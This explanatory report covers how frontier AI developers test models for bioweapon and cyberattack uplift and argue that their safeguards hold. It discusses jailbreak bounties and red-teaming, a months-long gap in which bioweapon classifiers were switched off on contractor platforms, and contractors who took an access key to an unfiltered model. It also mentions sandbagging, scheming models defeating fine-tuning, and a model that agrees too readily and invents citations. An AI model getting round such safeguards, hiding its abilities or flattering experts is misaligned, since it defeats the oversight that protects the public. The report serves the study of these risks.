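The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses the threshold for stronger protections. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of novices can write a sound plan with the tools of 2021, 30% with the best AI models of 2023, 50% with a rival's current model and 60% with the new model. The success rate with the new model is 3 times the rate with 2021 tools, 2 times the rate with 2023 models and 1.2 times the rate with the rival's model. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, it treated an uplift of 2.8 times as the threshold. The new model would cross it only against the 2021 baseline.

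OpenAI's and Google's baselines sound alike but will diverge, because OpenAI's is fixed at 2021 while Google's includes any progress in tools that don't use generative AI, such as better databases and laboratory kits. If those tools alone raised the success rate from 20% to 30%, and adding a generative AI model raised it to 60%, Google would measure a doubling and OpenAI a tripling.

Anthropic partly avoids the choice by giving two ratings in its Risk Reports. One is for the risk its models add to the risk from other companies' models, and the other is for the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. In February it gave the same rating for both.

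### The decisions of 2025

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model whose developer could no longer rely on the inability argument. Anthropic's most direct evidence was a trial in which people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The internet group scored 25%, people using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people using Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Everyone who used Opus 4 still made errors serious enough to make the plan fail.

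Opus 4 was therefore below the 2.8 mark, but its score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points, and at the top of that range the uplift would have been about 3.0. Sonnet 4 would have reached only about 2.1 at the top of its range. This difference fits Anthropic's next step, which was to apply the stricter ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4. Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also questioned both models at length and judged that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of the process, while Sonnet 4 did not help enough to matter.

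Anthropic calls this decision precautionary because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people who have basic scientific training. In a precautionary classification, the developer treats a model as past a threshold without having shown that it is. The developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so it has to defend its safeguards as if the danger were real.

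OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its alert threshold. This was a milder step, since reaching that threshold does not mean Google considers the model past the critical level. In its November report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google concluded that the model was below the critical level because its answers, though accurate and sometimes useful, were generally too incomplete to add much to what people with low to medium resources could do.

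When a developer classifies a model as a precaution, it has less reason to find out whether the model actually meets the threshold. Anthropic reserves its expensive human trials for models behind the frontier, where the results decide which safeguards apply. It compares stronger models with Opus 4 on automated tests and applies ASL-3 protections if their scores are similar or higher. This is a reasonable use of a testing budget, but in February 2026, nine months after the first such classification, Anthropic still had only the Opus 4 trial to report and said it was highly uncertain whether its models met the threshold.

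### A trial at the laboratory bench

A good written plan is only a proxy for success in a laboratory. Anthropic says its test results are hard to translate into real-world risk because nobody knows how skilled the attackers would be, the test tasks only approximate the real ones, and experts disagree about tacit knowledge, the practical skill of turning theory into working experiments.

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested practical skill directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus mid-2025 AI models. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus. The study was preregistered, and the investigators did not know who was in which group.

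The primary measure was how many people completed the whole sequence. In the AI group 5.2% did (about four people), compared with 6.6% in the internet group (about five). Neither this difference nor those on the individual tasks were statistically significant, although the AI group did better on four of the five tasks.

So few people finished that, in a trial of this size, the primary measure would probably have missed a doubling of the completion rate from 5% to 10%. The researchers later pooled the tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit. People in the AI group also probably got further through the intermediate steps. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence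 than a planned one.

The trial suggests that the paper exercise overstated what novices could do with the models of the time. The precaution may still have been justified, because an uplift of 1.4 or even 2 times could matter if the harm is a pandemic. For newer models, the trial shows that a model's high test score does not automatically give its users laboratory skill, which was probably still true in 2026. The gap may have changed in size, since newer models can guide longer projects and people have had more practice using them. Because the participants were novices, the trial provides no evidence about how much a model would help a well-funded team of scientists.

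Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. The case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work alone, but not how often people fail, since failures seldom become known. The trial is better evidence on that point.

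### From red-teaming effort to estimated risk

Once a developer treats a model as capable, it has to show that its safeguards work well enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, in their 2025 example of a safeguards argument, do this in four steps:

1. Red-teamers try to get harmful answers from the protected model, and the developer measures how much effort each success takes.
2. The developer puts that effort into an uplift model, a calculation of how many would-be attackers would persist and how much the answers would then help them.
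3. The uplift model produces an estimate of the expected harm, which the developer compares with the limit it has set.
4. After release, the developer keeps red-teaming and updates the estimate, so that it can respond before the risk passes the limit.

A simplified version of the calculation shows how the steps connect. Let N be the number of serious attempts in a year, p₀ the chance that an attempt succeeds with other tools, p₁ the chance with the model's full help, and s the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. The expected number of extra successful attacks a year is

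N × s × (p₁ − p₀).

If attackers make ten attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success without the model and 3% with it, then with no safeguards (s = 1) the model adds 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. If the red-teamers' results imply that only one attacker in twenty would get through (s = 0.05), the figure falls to 0.01, or one a century. These numbers are invented, and every input except s rests on judgement about people nobody has been able to study. The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't lead more people to try. Its main use is to show which assumption matters most and to turn a finding such as "this took our testers three weeks" into an estimate of added attacks that a decision-maker can weigh.

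Anthropic's February argument for known weapons has a similar structure but no final number. It claims that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so the jailbreaks to worry about are those that work across the whole subject without making the answers worse. To find them, Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new one, and more than a hundred people a month have taken part. In 2025 it estimated that a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on at most one day in five to ten. By February 2026 it had not learned of any since May 2025. It had learned of private ones, which took longer to fix than it had hoped.

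The first step of the argument is the weakest, because an attacker might get a detailed plan in a single session and then work from it without further help. Anthropic did not claim to know whether this would work. It expected people with months to spend to gain more from continuing help, and noted that its classifiers, smaller AI models that screen questions and answers, are also meant to block brief requests.

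The safeguards also have deliberate exemptions. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, a few hundred other users were also exempt, and the US government could use Claude without the classifiers on its secret networks. Anthropic vets the organisations and watches for stolen access keys. For these users, the safety argument depends more on people and institutions than on classifiers.

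### The traffic that had no filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had not been running on the separate platforms where paid outside workers talk to its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, this lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed the classifiers, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a warning.

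Outside vendors had vetted these workers, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors could not have screened out even a CB-1 attacker. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them before April 2026.

Suppose one of the ten attackers in the invented example above takes such a job. For that person, s is 1 and the expected number of extra attacks is 0.02. The other nine add 0.009 between them, for a total of 0.029. This is almost three times the estimate based on the red-teamers' results, even though those results were correct for the product they tested.

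The gap also disabled the fourth step, since the developer had no logs from which to update its estimate. Anthropic regularly sent the same test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's clouds, to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. This check might have caught the problem, but Anthropic had not thought of the feedback platforms as a place where risk could arise. In the same February report, it wrote that it would regard a classifier outage as somewhat worse than a period with a working jailbreak, and that it expected outages to be rare, although one had by then been running for nine months.

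Afterwards Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to review everything the people on these platforms had written, and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Its own teams produced 757, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

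That conclusion is probably right, given that real attackers are rare, but two parts of the reasoning are weak. First, the 133 million exchanges average about 2,660 per person, so a patient worker could have collected a lot of advice in short conversations. Second, The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought an attacker could have used a red-teaming job as a route. That job would have given the attacker an excuse to ask dangerous questions. If exactly one of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 8% chance of including it.

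Anthropic raised its February risk rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", and wrote that discovering this gap made other unknown gaps more likely. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) treats the incident accounts as the useful part of Anthropic's report and the risk labels as the least interesting. The labels still carry some information, since a company rarely revises its own published assessment for the worse. But the incident shows that "the safeguards hold" also means they are switched on everywhere the model runs, and red-teaming the main product provides no evidence of that.

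In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. They had access to that model without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip.

### Why Anthropic says the novel-weapons threshold is uncrossed

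In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not substantially help a well-resourced team develop a new weapon. Its supporting test results were mixed. The model did better than people in the automated tests, and the reassuring results came from experts who worked with it.

| Test | Claude's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Creative biology questions | 0.603 | 0.14 for people with PhDs |
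| Processing genetic data (tested on Opus 4.5) | 0.732 | 0.623 for human experts |
| Difficult analytical problems in biology | 0.615 | 0.573 for people |
| Protocols that PhD-level experts wrote with Claude's help | 5.6 critical errors on average | Anthropic required at least 1.8 to rule out the danger |
| Two days of conversation with specialists | Faster research, few new ideas | No numerical mark |

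The specialists found that the model summarised papers well and produced ideas quickly, but that it agreed with them too readily, invented citations, and could not reliably tell good ideas from implausible ones. The inability argument for novel weapons therefore depended on the model's poor scientific judgement, which is hard to measure and likely to improve.

At that time the threshold covered models that could "significantly help" such a team create weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. On 26 May Anthropic revised it to cover models that can "functionally substitute" for the rare specialists, perhaps a few hundred worldwide, without whom a team could not design and use a new weapon. Anthropic said the new wording better tracks the threat it worries about. The revised threshold requires less harm, since damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough, but a more capable model.

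In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. It also concluded that the model did not cross the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. Under the February wording, the first statement is close to an admission that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic did not say that the help would extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19.

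Anthropic has a reasonable case for the change. "Significantly help" is vague, and excellent software for reading the literature might meet it. If a shortage of experts holds back weapons programmes, the ability to replace those experts is what matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as the main scenario but worries about ignoring every other one. For example, a state programme that already employs a leading specialist doesn't need a substitute, so a model that cut its work from six years to two might not cross the threshold, even though it would be very dangerous. Mowshowitz also expects companies to alter a threshold when a model crosses it in a way they consider harmless, and wants the bar for such changes to be much higher, especially when a release is pending. The timing supports his concern, since the new wording came about two weeks before the card that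 needed it.

The August report kept the rating for novel weapons at "low", with substantial uncertainty. An outside assessment of a later model, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably does not cross the threshold. It objects that the conclusion depends on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated task had two to ten times the model's resources, so its score may understate its capability. They also found no sign that anyone outside Anthropic had checked the chemical and biological findings before release, although outsiders had examined a near-final version of the model for other risks, such as autonomy.

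Developers could rely on safeguards if the inability argument failed, but safeguards block more legitimate work here than they do for known weapons, because useful and dangerous biology overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, with the same weights and broader filters. Anthropic first released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and later loosened the filters, while it kept Mythos 5 for invited organisations. In February it had doubted whether any way of making this risk very low would justify the harm to medical research.

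The likely attackers are also stronger. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company had disrupted since December 2025, none of it involving Fable or Mythos models. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a research group, read the report before its release and told reporters that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. For a model past the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends security that can stop well-resourced attackers from stealing it. Its current protections do not cover states that attack with previously unknown software flaws, and it says no other frontier developer's do either. If a model could replace the scarce specialists,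 Anthropic would not yet have a safeguards argument that holds against the states most likely to want that model.

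## The argument that a model cannot do serious cyber harm

A developer that releases a model because the model failed a set of hacking tests relies on a long, mostly unstated argument. Goemans and colleagues wrote that argument out, from the cyber claim C1.1 down to individual test scores. It is an inability argument, so it has to hold even without safeguards.

The table lists the main claims below C1.1. A label ending in "x" marks a side-claim.

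| Node | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| C2.1 | The model would not uplift attackers who use conventional methods | Claims about particular threat models |
| C2.2 | The model poses no risk of novel attacks | Monitoring, a revision protocol, an emergency protocol |
| C3.1 | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to a higher level in attacks on critical infrastructure | Scores on proxy tasks |
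| C3.x | The developer chose the right threat models | Risk modelling by respected outsiders, or their review of the developer's own |
| C4.1, C4.2 | The model stays below a threshold in finding flaws and in exploiting them | Results from several test settings |
| C4.x | The tasks and thresholds are adequate | Experiments with people of known skill, expert estimates |
| C6.x | The test settings suit the threat model | Expert input |
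| C7.1 | In one setting, the model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice | The score, with a second review |
| C7.x | The testers drew out the model's ability | Records, transcripts, audits, fine-tuning results |

### Conventional and novel attacks

Conventional attacks use techniques that defenders already understand and see in use, so specialists can list them and build tests for them. Nobody can write tests for novel attacks, so the developer has to rely on measures it takes after release.

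For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues ask for evidence of three arrangements. First, the developer monitors its model, the products people build with it and the wider threat landscape, with help from government agencies and from industry groups that exchange warnings. Second, it has a protocol for revising the safety case when the threats change. Third, it has an emergency protocol for taking the model offline if the safety case is failing. The emergency protocol doesn't work for a model whose weights people have downloaded, because nobody can recall the copies. A company that can shut its model down also has strong commercial reasons not to.

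*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this part of the template with hypothetical figures. The company detects a novel attack within one day, revises the safety case within another five and takes the model offline within one more. It then argues that a week is short enough, because no past novel attack did more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection. The detection step is doubtful, since attackers try to stay hidden and have sometimes exploited flaws unnoticed for long periods.

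A deeper problem is that if the monitoring might miss something, somebody has to assess the remaining risk, and nobody can do that for an unknown kind of attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience. The company could also make a weaker claim. Monitoring and a shutdown plan can support the claim that it would limit the damage from a novel attack, but not that there is no risk of one.

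### Threat models and proxy tasks

In the procedure from *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), evaluators start with the decision a test has to inform, such as whether to release a model. They then choose threat models, work out which capabilities the AI system would need in each, and set the threshold last. This order matters because a score on a hacking benchmark can't be interpreted as evidence about safety until somebody has specified who might use the ability and for what.

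Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers. The lowest is a non-technical novice, such as a disgruntled worker, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The highest is a well-resourced state that can spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation. Uplift means raising an attacker to the equivalent of a higher tier. In C3.1, the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst, and the next tier is a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Both have about the same budget, so they differ mostly in skill.

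Developers can limit their assessment to the easiest threat models, but governments keep some attack methods secret, so a developer may need help from national cybersecurity authorities to know which threat models are easiest.

The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of characters. They are easy to grade because the player either finds the string or doesn't. One set covers finding flaws and another covers exploiting them. The flaw-finding challenges range from locating a known flaw, given a short description, to discovering complex flaws that existing tools miss.

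To set the threshold, evaluators need to know how each tier performs without the model. Ideally, they would have non-experts and apprentices attempt the challenges with only internet search. Study volunteers may be less determined than real attackers, so evaluators also ask experts to estimate how each tier would do. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks they know the model does badly on. Another is that a total score might hide what the model can do when it combines skills.

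### Test settings and elicitation

The same challenge can produce different scores in different settings. In an automated test, the model works alone inside software that lets it run commands. In a variant of this test, a person gives the model hints or adjusts the software. In a human uplift experiment, people attempt the tasks with the model as a chat assistant. Goemans and colleagues want developers to consider more than one setting because a technically skilled attacker might get better results by building an agent than by chatting with the model.

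How hard testers should try to draw out a model's cyber abilities depends on the attacker in the threat model. A modest effort may be enough if the attackers are amateurs. The most demanding standard requires tools, scaffolding, fine-tuning on suitable data and repeated rounds of improvement until further work yields little. Testers also monitor public leaderboards after release in case someone finds a better technique.

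Fine-tuning a model on demonstrations provides the strongest evidence that it lacks an ability, but Clymer and colleagues call this the gold standard only for strategies that the demonstrations include. A state with a private database of software flaws could train the model on better examples than the developer has. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the thresholds low enough that a moderate improvement by attackers would still not make the model dangerous.

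### A worked branch

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer wants to know whether its model would help a data analyst with no security training break into a water company as well as an apprentice could. It writes three sets of 100 challenges, one for each step of the attack: finding a flaw, exploiting it, and moving from the first machine to the ones that control the pumps. (The template has only the first two sets.)

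The developer tests analysts and apprentices who have only the internet to help them, then sets each cut-off ten percentage points below the apprentices' pass rate. It tests the model both as an assistant to analysts and working on its own under a tester's supervision.

| Proxy task | Analyst, internet only | Apprentice, internet only | Cut-off | Analyst with model | Model, supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
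| Find a flaw | 10% | 40% | 30% | 18% | 15% |
| Exploit it | 5% | 35% | 25% | 9% | 12% |
| Reach the pump controls | 2% | 25% | 15% | 4% | 5% |

All six scores are below the cut-offs, so C7.1 is true in both settings. The argument then moves up the tree, and each step depends on a side-claim:

1. If the testers drew out the model's ability (C7.x), the scores show what the model can do in those settings.
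2. If the settings cover the ways an analyst would use the model (C6.x), the model cannot get this attacker past the cut-offs.
3. If an analyst below the cut-offs could not attack a real water company as well as an apprentice (C4.x), then C3.1 is true.
4. If every other conventional threat model is covered or harder (C3.x), the model gives no unacceptable uplift, which is C2.1.

The developer still needs C2.2, on novel attacks, to reach the claim about cyber risk as a whole.

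A model can help an attacker and still be judged to provide "no unacceptable uplift". Suppose that the pass rates were also the chances of success in a real attack, and that the three steps were independent. An analyst would succeed once in 10,000 attempts without the model (0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02) and about 6.5 times with it. An apprentice would succeed 350 times. The model makes the analyst more than six times as likely to succeed, but the analyst is still far below the higher tier, so this does not count as uplift under the template. The increase could matter if many more people start trying. Goemans and colleagues recognise this gap and call for a definition of uplift that includes more frequent and larger attacks as well as more skilful ones.

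### Where the conclusion breaks

Barnett and Thiergart's earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), identified the assumptions that every argument of this kind makes about an existing model: the developer has considered all the relevant threats, the proxy tasks are a good measure of the dangerous tasks, and the testers have drawn out the model's abilities. The worked branch shows what happens when one of these assumptions is false and everything else stays the same.

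**Weak elicitation.** Suppose the testers tried only a few simple prompts, and a hobbyist later publishes scaffolding that raises the model's score on finding flaws from 15% to 45%, above the apprentices' 40%. C7.1 is still true, because the model did score 15% in the developer's test, but C7.x is false and the inference fails at the first step. The cut-offs in this example allow for the supervised model's scores to double, but real gains have been much larger. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of flaws of one type. With new scaffolding, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

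In practice, elicitation often does not meet the template's standard. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* criticizes companies for not testing versions trained specifically for a dangerous task. Only OpenAI had committed to this testing, and there was little evidence that it had followed through.

**A missing threat model.** Suppose the developer never considered targeted phishing, in which an attacker writes personalised messages to trick employees into revealing their passwords. A novice's messages fool 2% of the staff without the model and 12% with its help, while an apprentice's own messages fool 10%. The model has made the novice more effective than an apprentice without finding any software flaws. C3.1 remains true, but C3.x is false, so C2.1 is no longer supported.

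Testing only the easiest attacks works as a shortcut if abilities come in a fixed order, so that a model that fails at the easy attacks also fails at the harder ones. But a language model may write excellent emails and be poor at finding software flaws, so the attacks that are easy for a model can differ from those that are easy for a person. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, which deals with a different danger, requires either that the tests cover every relevant capability or that poor results on them strongly predict poor results on the capabilities they leave out.

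**A proxy harder than the real step.** Suppose the flaw-finding challenges all involve flaws that no existing tool can detect, but the water company runs old software with flaws that anyone can look up. The model passes 15% of the challenges but would spot the company's flaws as reliably as an apprentice. The developer wrongly concludes that the model is safe. This is the most dangerous of the proxy errors because the test results look reassuring.

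**A proxy easier than the real step.** Now suppose the challenges involve short, simple programs, while the water company's software is large and well defended. The model passes half of them, well above the cut-off, so the developer can no longer argue that it cannot do serious cyber harm. But the model may still be unable to attack the company, in which case the mistake leads to a delay, a harder test or some unnecessary safeguards. If the model had failed these easy challenges, the case for its safety would have been stronger than in the worked branch.

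Developers should therefore prefer a proxy that is too easy over one that is too hard. In a checklist of biases, Barrett and colleagues advise teams that notice they have picked a particularly difficult proxy to replace it with an easier one.

Unmotivated volunteers bias the results in both directions. If the apprentices don't try hard, their pass rate falls and so does the cut-off, which makes the test stricter. If the analysts using the model don't try hard, they score too low, which makes the model look safer. A developer can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

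### Why failing an easy test counts for more than passing it

A person who can't swim one length of a pool can't swim the English Channel. A person who can swim one length probably can't either. Proxy tasks work in the same way. Let D mean that the model is capable of the dangerous task and P mean that it is capable of the proxy. The developer chooses a proxy that any dangerous model would have to pass:

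D ⇒ P

If a model can't do the proxy task, it can't do the dangerous task. But being able to do the proxy task doesn't show whether it can do the dangerous one, because plenty of harmless models can do the proxy task too.

The evidence is rarely so clear-cut, so probabilities help. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. The pass rates below are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them using Bayes' rule.

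| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a fail | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 60% | 3% | 28% |
| Hard | 40% | 2% | 13% | 83% |

Failing the easy test lowers the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 3%, while passing raises it only to 28%. With the hard test, passing changes the estimate more than failing does. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe should start with easy tests, and one who wants to know whether a strong model is dangerous needs hard ones. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* recommends the hard tests. A discussion of the paper adds that a pass should be compared with the results of people working without the AI, because if they succeed just as often, restricting the AI will probably not reduce the risk.

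Elicitation complicates this, because when a model fails a test, testers observe only that they didn't get it to do the task, and it may still be able to. Barnett and Thiergart therefore argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this point commonplace now. In the example, if weak elicitation meant that only 70% of dangerous models passed the easy test, a fail would lower the chance of danger only to 16%.

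So passing a test is solid evidence that a model has the ability tested, though that ability may not matter for serious cyber harm. A failure would show that the model can't do such harm if testers could be sure it was genuine. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing can still be good enough for misuse, because testers only have to get more out of the model than attackers will, not find its absolute limit. They can do that if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it. The advantage disappears if somebody steals the weights, so an inability argument can depend on the developer's security as well as on the model. Clymer and colleagues similarly require the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with attackers.

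### How much confidence the argument supports

The claims in the template are either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues would like future versions to state how confident the developer is in each. Barrett and colleagues tried this on the fragment about the timetable for novel attacks, which has seven components that must all hold. If the components are independent and the confidence in each is p, the confidence in the whole fragment is p⁷. For 95% overall, each component needs about 99.3%. Their illustrative figures were lower, such as 60% for detecting every novel attack within a day, and gave an overall confidence of about 20%.

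This is a serious difficulty for a long argument, but the method overstates it. The components share staff, budgets and information, so they are not independent. Multiplying also penalises thoroughness, since a developer that states an assumption ends up with a lower number than one that leaves it out. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge both problems and recommend using the numbers mainly to compare arguments and decide which doubts to tackle first. They also cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed calculating confidence numerically negatively and one viewed it positively.

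Their estimates of how likely the template's defeaters are to hold are less useful. They asked 50 copies of a small OpenAI model, playing roles such as futurist and economist, to agree on probabilities. The panel put seven of the eight defeaters between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a scheming model could get round fine-tuning, at 19%. The estimates barely changed when the researchers repeated the process, but the copies come from the same model and probably share its mistakes.

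Goemans and colleagues raise more practical doubts. They note that reliable data on human uplift is scarce, which weakens any argument that depends on comparing attackers of different skill, and they leave open how many test settings are enough. Their template takes the acceptable level of risk as given, assuming that somebody has already weighed it against the model's benefits.

Many of the remaining doubts are about whether the company will choose fair tasks, report awkward results and, if necessary, shut down a profitable product. AISI therefore also wants organisational arguments in a full safety case. Barrett and colleagues give an example of why a technical test cannot replace these. A successful rehearsal of a company's emergency protocol is weak evidence if there are signs that managers would ignore the protocol under pressure. They recommend appointing people to find flaws in the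 safety case, first inside the company and then outside it. In one precedent they cite, outside reviewers of a missile defence system discovered that it could launch by accident.

### When the template stops applying

An inability argument weakens as a model's scores near the threshold. In the worked branch, a five-point error in the 30% cut-off for finding flaws would not affect the result for a model that scores 15%, but it could change the result for one that scores 27%. AISI also expects other uncertainties to matter more as scores rise, including how well the tests represent real attacks and whether the model is sandbagging. Buck Shlegeris, an evaluations researcher quoted in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, predicted that inability arguments would fail within a year.

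A developer whose model crosses a cut-off may replace the proxy with a harder one if it can show that any dangerous model would also pass the new one. Once the model passes the hardest proxy that meets this condition, C3.1 has no support. Filters and identity checks cannot provide support for C3.1, because C2.1 concerns what the model could do "even absent safeguards".

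## Cyber thresholds and the reports on models that reached them

In April 2025 OpenAI could still argue that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not capable enough to pose severe cybersecurity risks, although it expected this to change soon. On 1 September 2026 it gave its Astra model the highest cyber rating in its framework. Google's cyber threshold measures something different from OpenAI's, and Anthropic has no cyber threshold.

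### What the thresholds require

Cyber thresholds use two terms from computer security. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists.

| | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Google, cyber uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm |
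| Target | "Reasonably hardened", for whole attacks | Many hardened, critical real-world systems for exploits; hardened targets for attacks | None named |
| Human role | Reduced by automation, to an unstated degree | None for exploits; for attacks, a person gives only a general goal | Not stated |
| Comparison | Existing bottlenecks | None | A world without generative AI |

A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions to reach the Critical level, so one that was excellent at finding and exploiting flaws would qualify even if it couldn't plan an attack on a company.

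The High level is looser because the words "including by" make automation only one example of how a model might remove bottlenecks, and OpenAI doesn't explain what else would count. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* takes the level to require automation, and objects that a model could make human attackers far more effective before it automated anything. On the looser reading, OpenAI could rate such a model High, but almost any good hacking tool would also qualify, since they all remove some bottleneck. The same piece said in 2025 that the Critical level sounded "extremely high". Astra reached that level less than 17 months after OpenAI published the wording.

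Google's threshold requires it to estimate how much damage attackers would do with the model that they could not do without generative AI, rather than check the model against a list of skills. A model that wrote convincing scam emails to millions of people might therefore cross the threshold without being able to find a zero-day, while a model that was excellent at finding software flaws might stay below it if Google's analysts expected attackers to gain little. This threshold is closer to what people worry about than OpenAI's, but it is much harder for an outsider to check.

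Google recommends only moderate security for the weights of a model past this level. It accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, but expects automated defence and changes in people's behaviour to limit the damage. OpenAI, by contrast, calls for a halt to development when a model reaches its Critical level.

Google sets an alert threshold below its critical cyber level to warn when a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. It can test more often when progress is fast. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google placed the model above the alert threshold but below the critical level, so Google was still making an inability argument, though with a warning. Unlike biology, cyberattack has no lower "tracked" level that might cover such a model.

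### The threshold Anthropic doesn't have

The clearest published comparison of cyber thresholds is the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), which gives each member's wording as of January 2026. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The threshold listed for Anthropic is a model that can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by finding chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

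Anthropic's policy at the time listed this as a capability under investigation, with no required safeguards for a model that had it. The Forum published its comparison on 13 February, and Anthropic replaced the policy eleven days later. Anthropic's current list of thresholds has no entry for cyberattack.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic, in its February 2026 Risk Report, considers defences easier to build in cybersecurity than in biology. Google gives a similar reason for moderate security. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines in days, and the model that finds a flaw can help write the fix. This argument is weaker if models find flaws faster than people can repair them.

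Anthropic restricts its strongest hacking models, as it did with Mythos Preview, even though no cyber threshold requires it to. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 only to organisations it had picked. This looks much like what OpenAI did with Astra the same week, but Anthropic has no published rule for when such a restriction must start, how strong it must be, or when it can end. It could sell an equally capable hacking model to everyone next year without breaking a cyber threshold.

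### How companies decide that a model has crossed

The Frontier Model Forum found that most of its members' cyber thresholds describe either a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or a model that carries out whole attacks by itself. The shared method starts with a threat model that covers the attacker's skills and tools, the target, and the sequence of attack steps. Developers then identify the steps that usually stop attackers and test whether the AI model helps with them.

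| Type of test | What happens | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | The model solves set hacking puzzles | Solutions may be in its training data, and it knows exactly what to look for |
| Cyber range | The model attacks a simulated network in many steps | The network has no defenders |
| Benchmark | The model answers standard questions or does standard tasks | Scores reach the maximum, or the model has seen the answers |
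| Red-teaming | Security experts probe the model | Results depend on the experts, so they are hard to compare |
| Controlled trial | People attempt tasks with and without the model | It measures help to people and misses what the model does alone |

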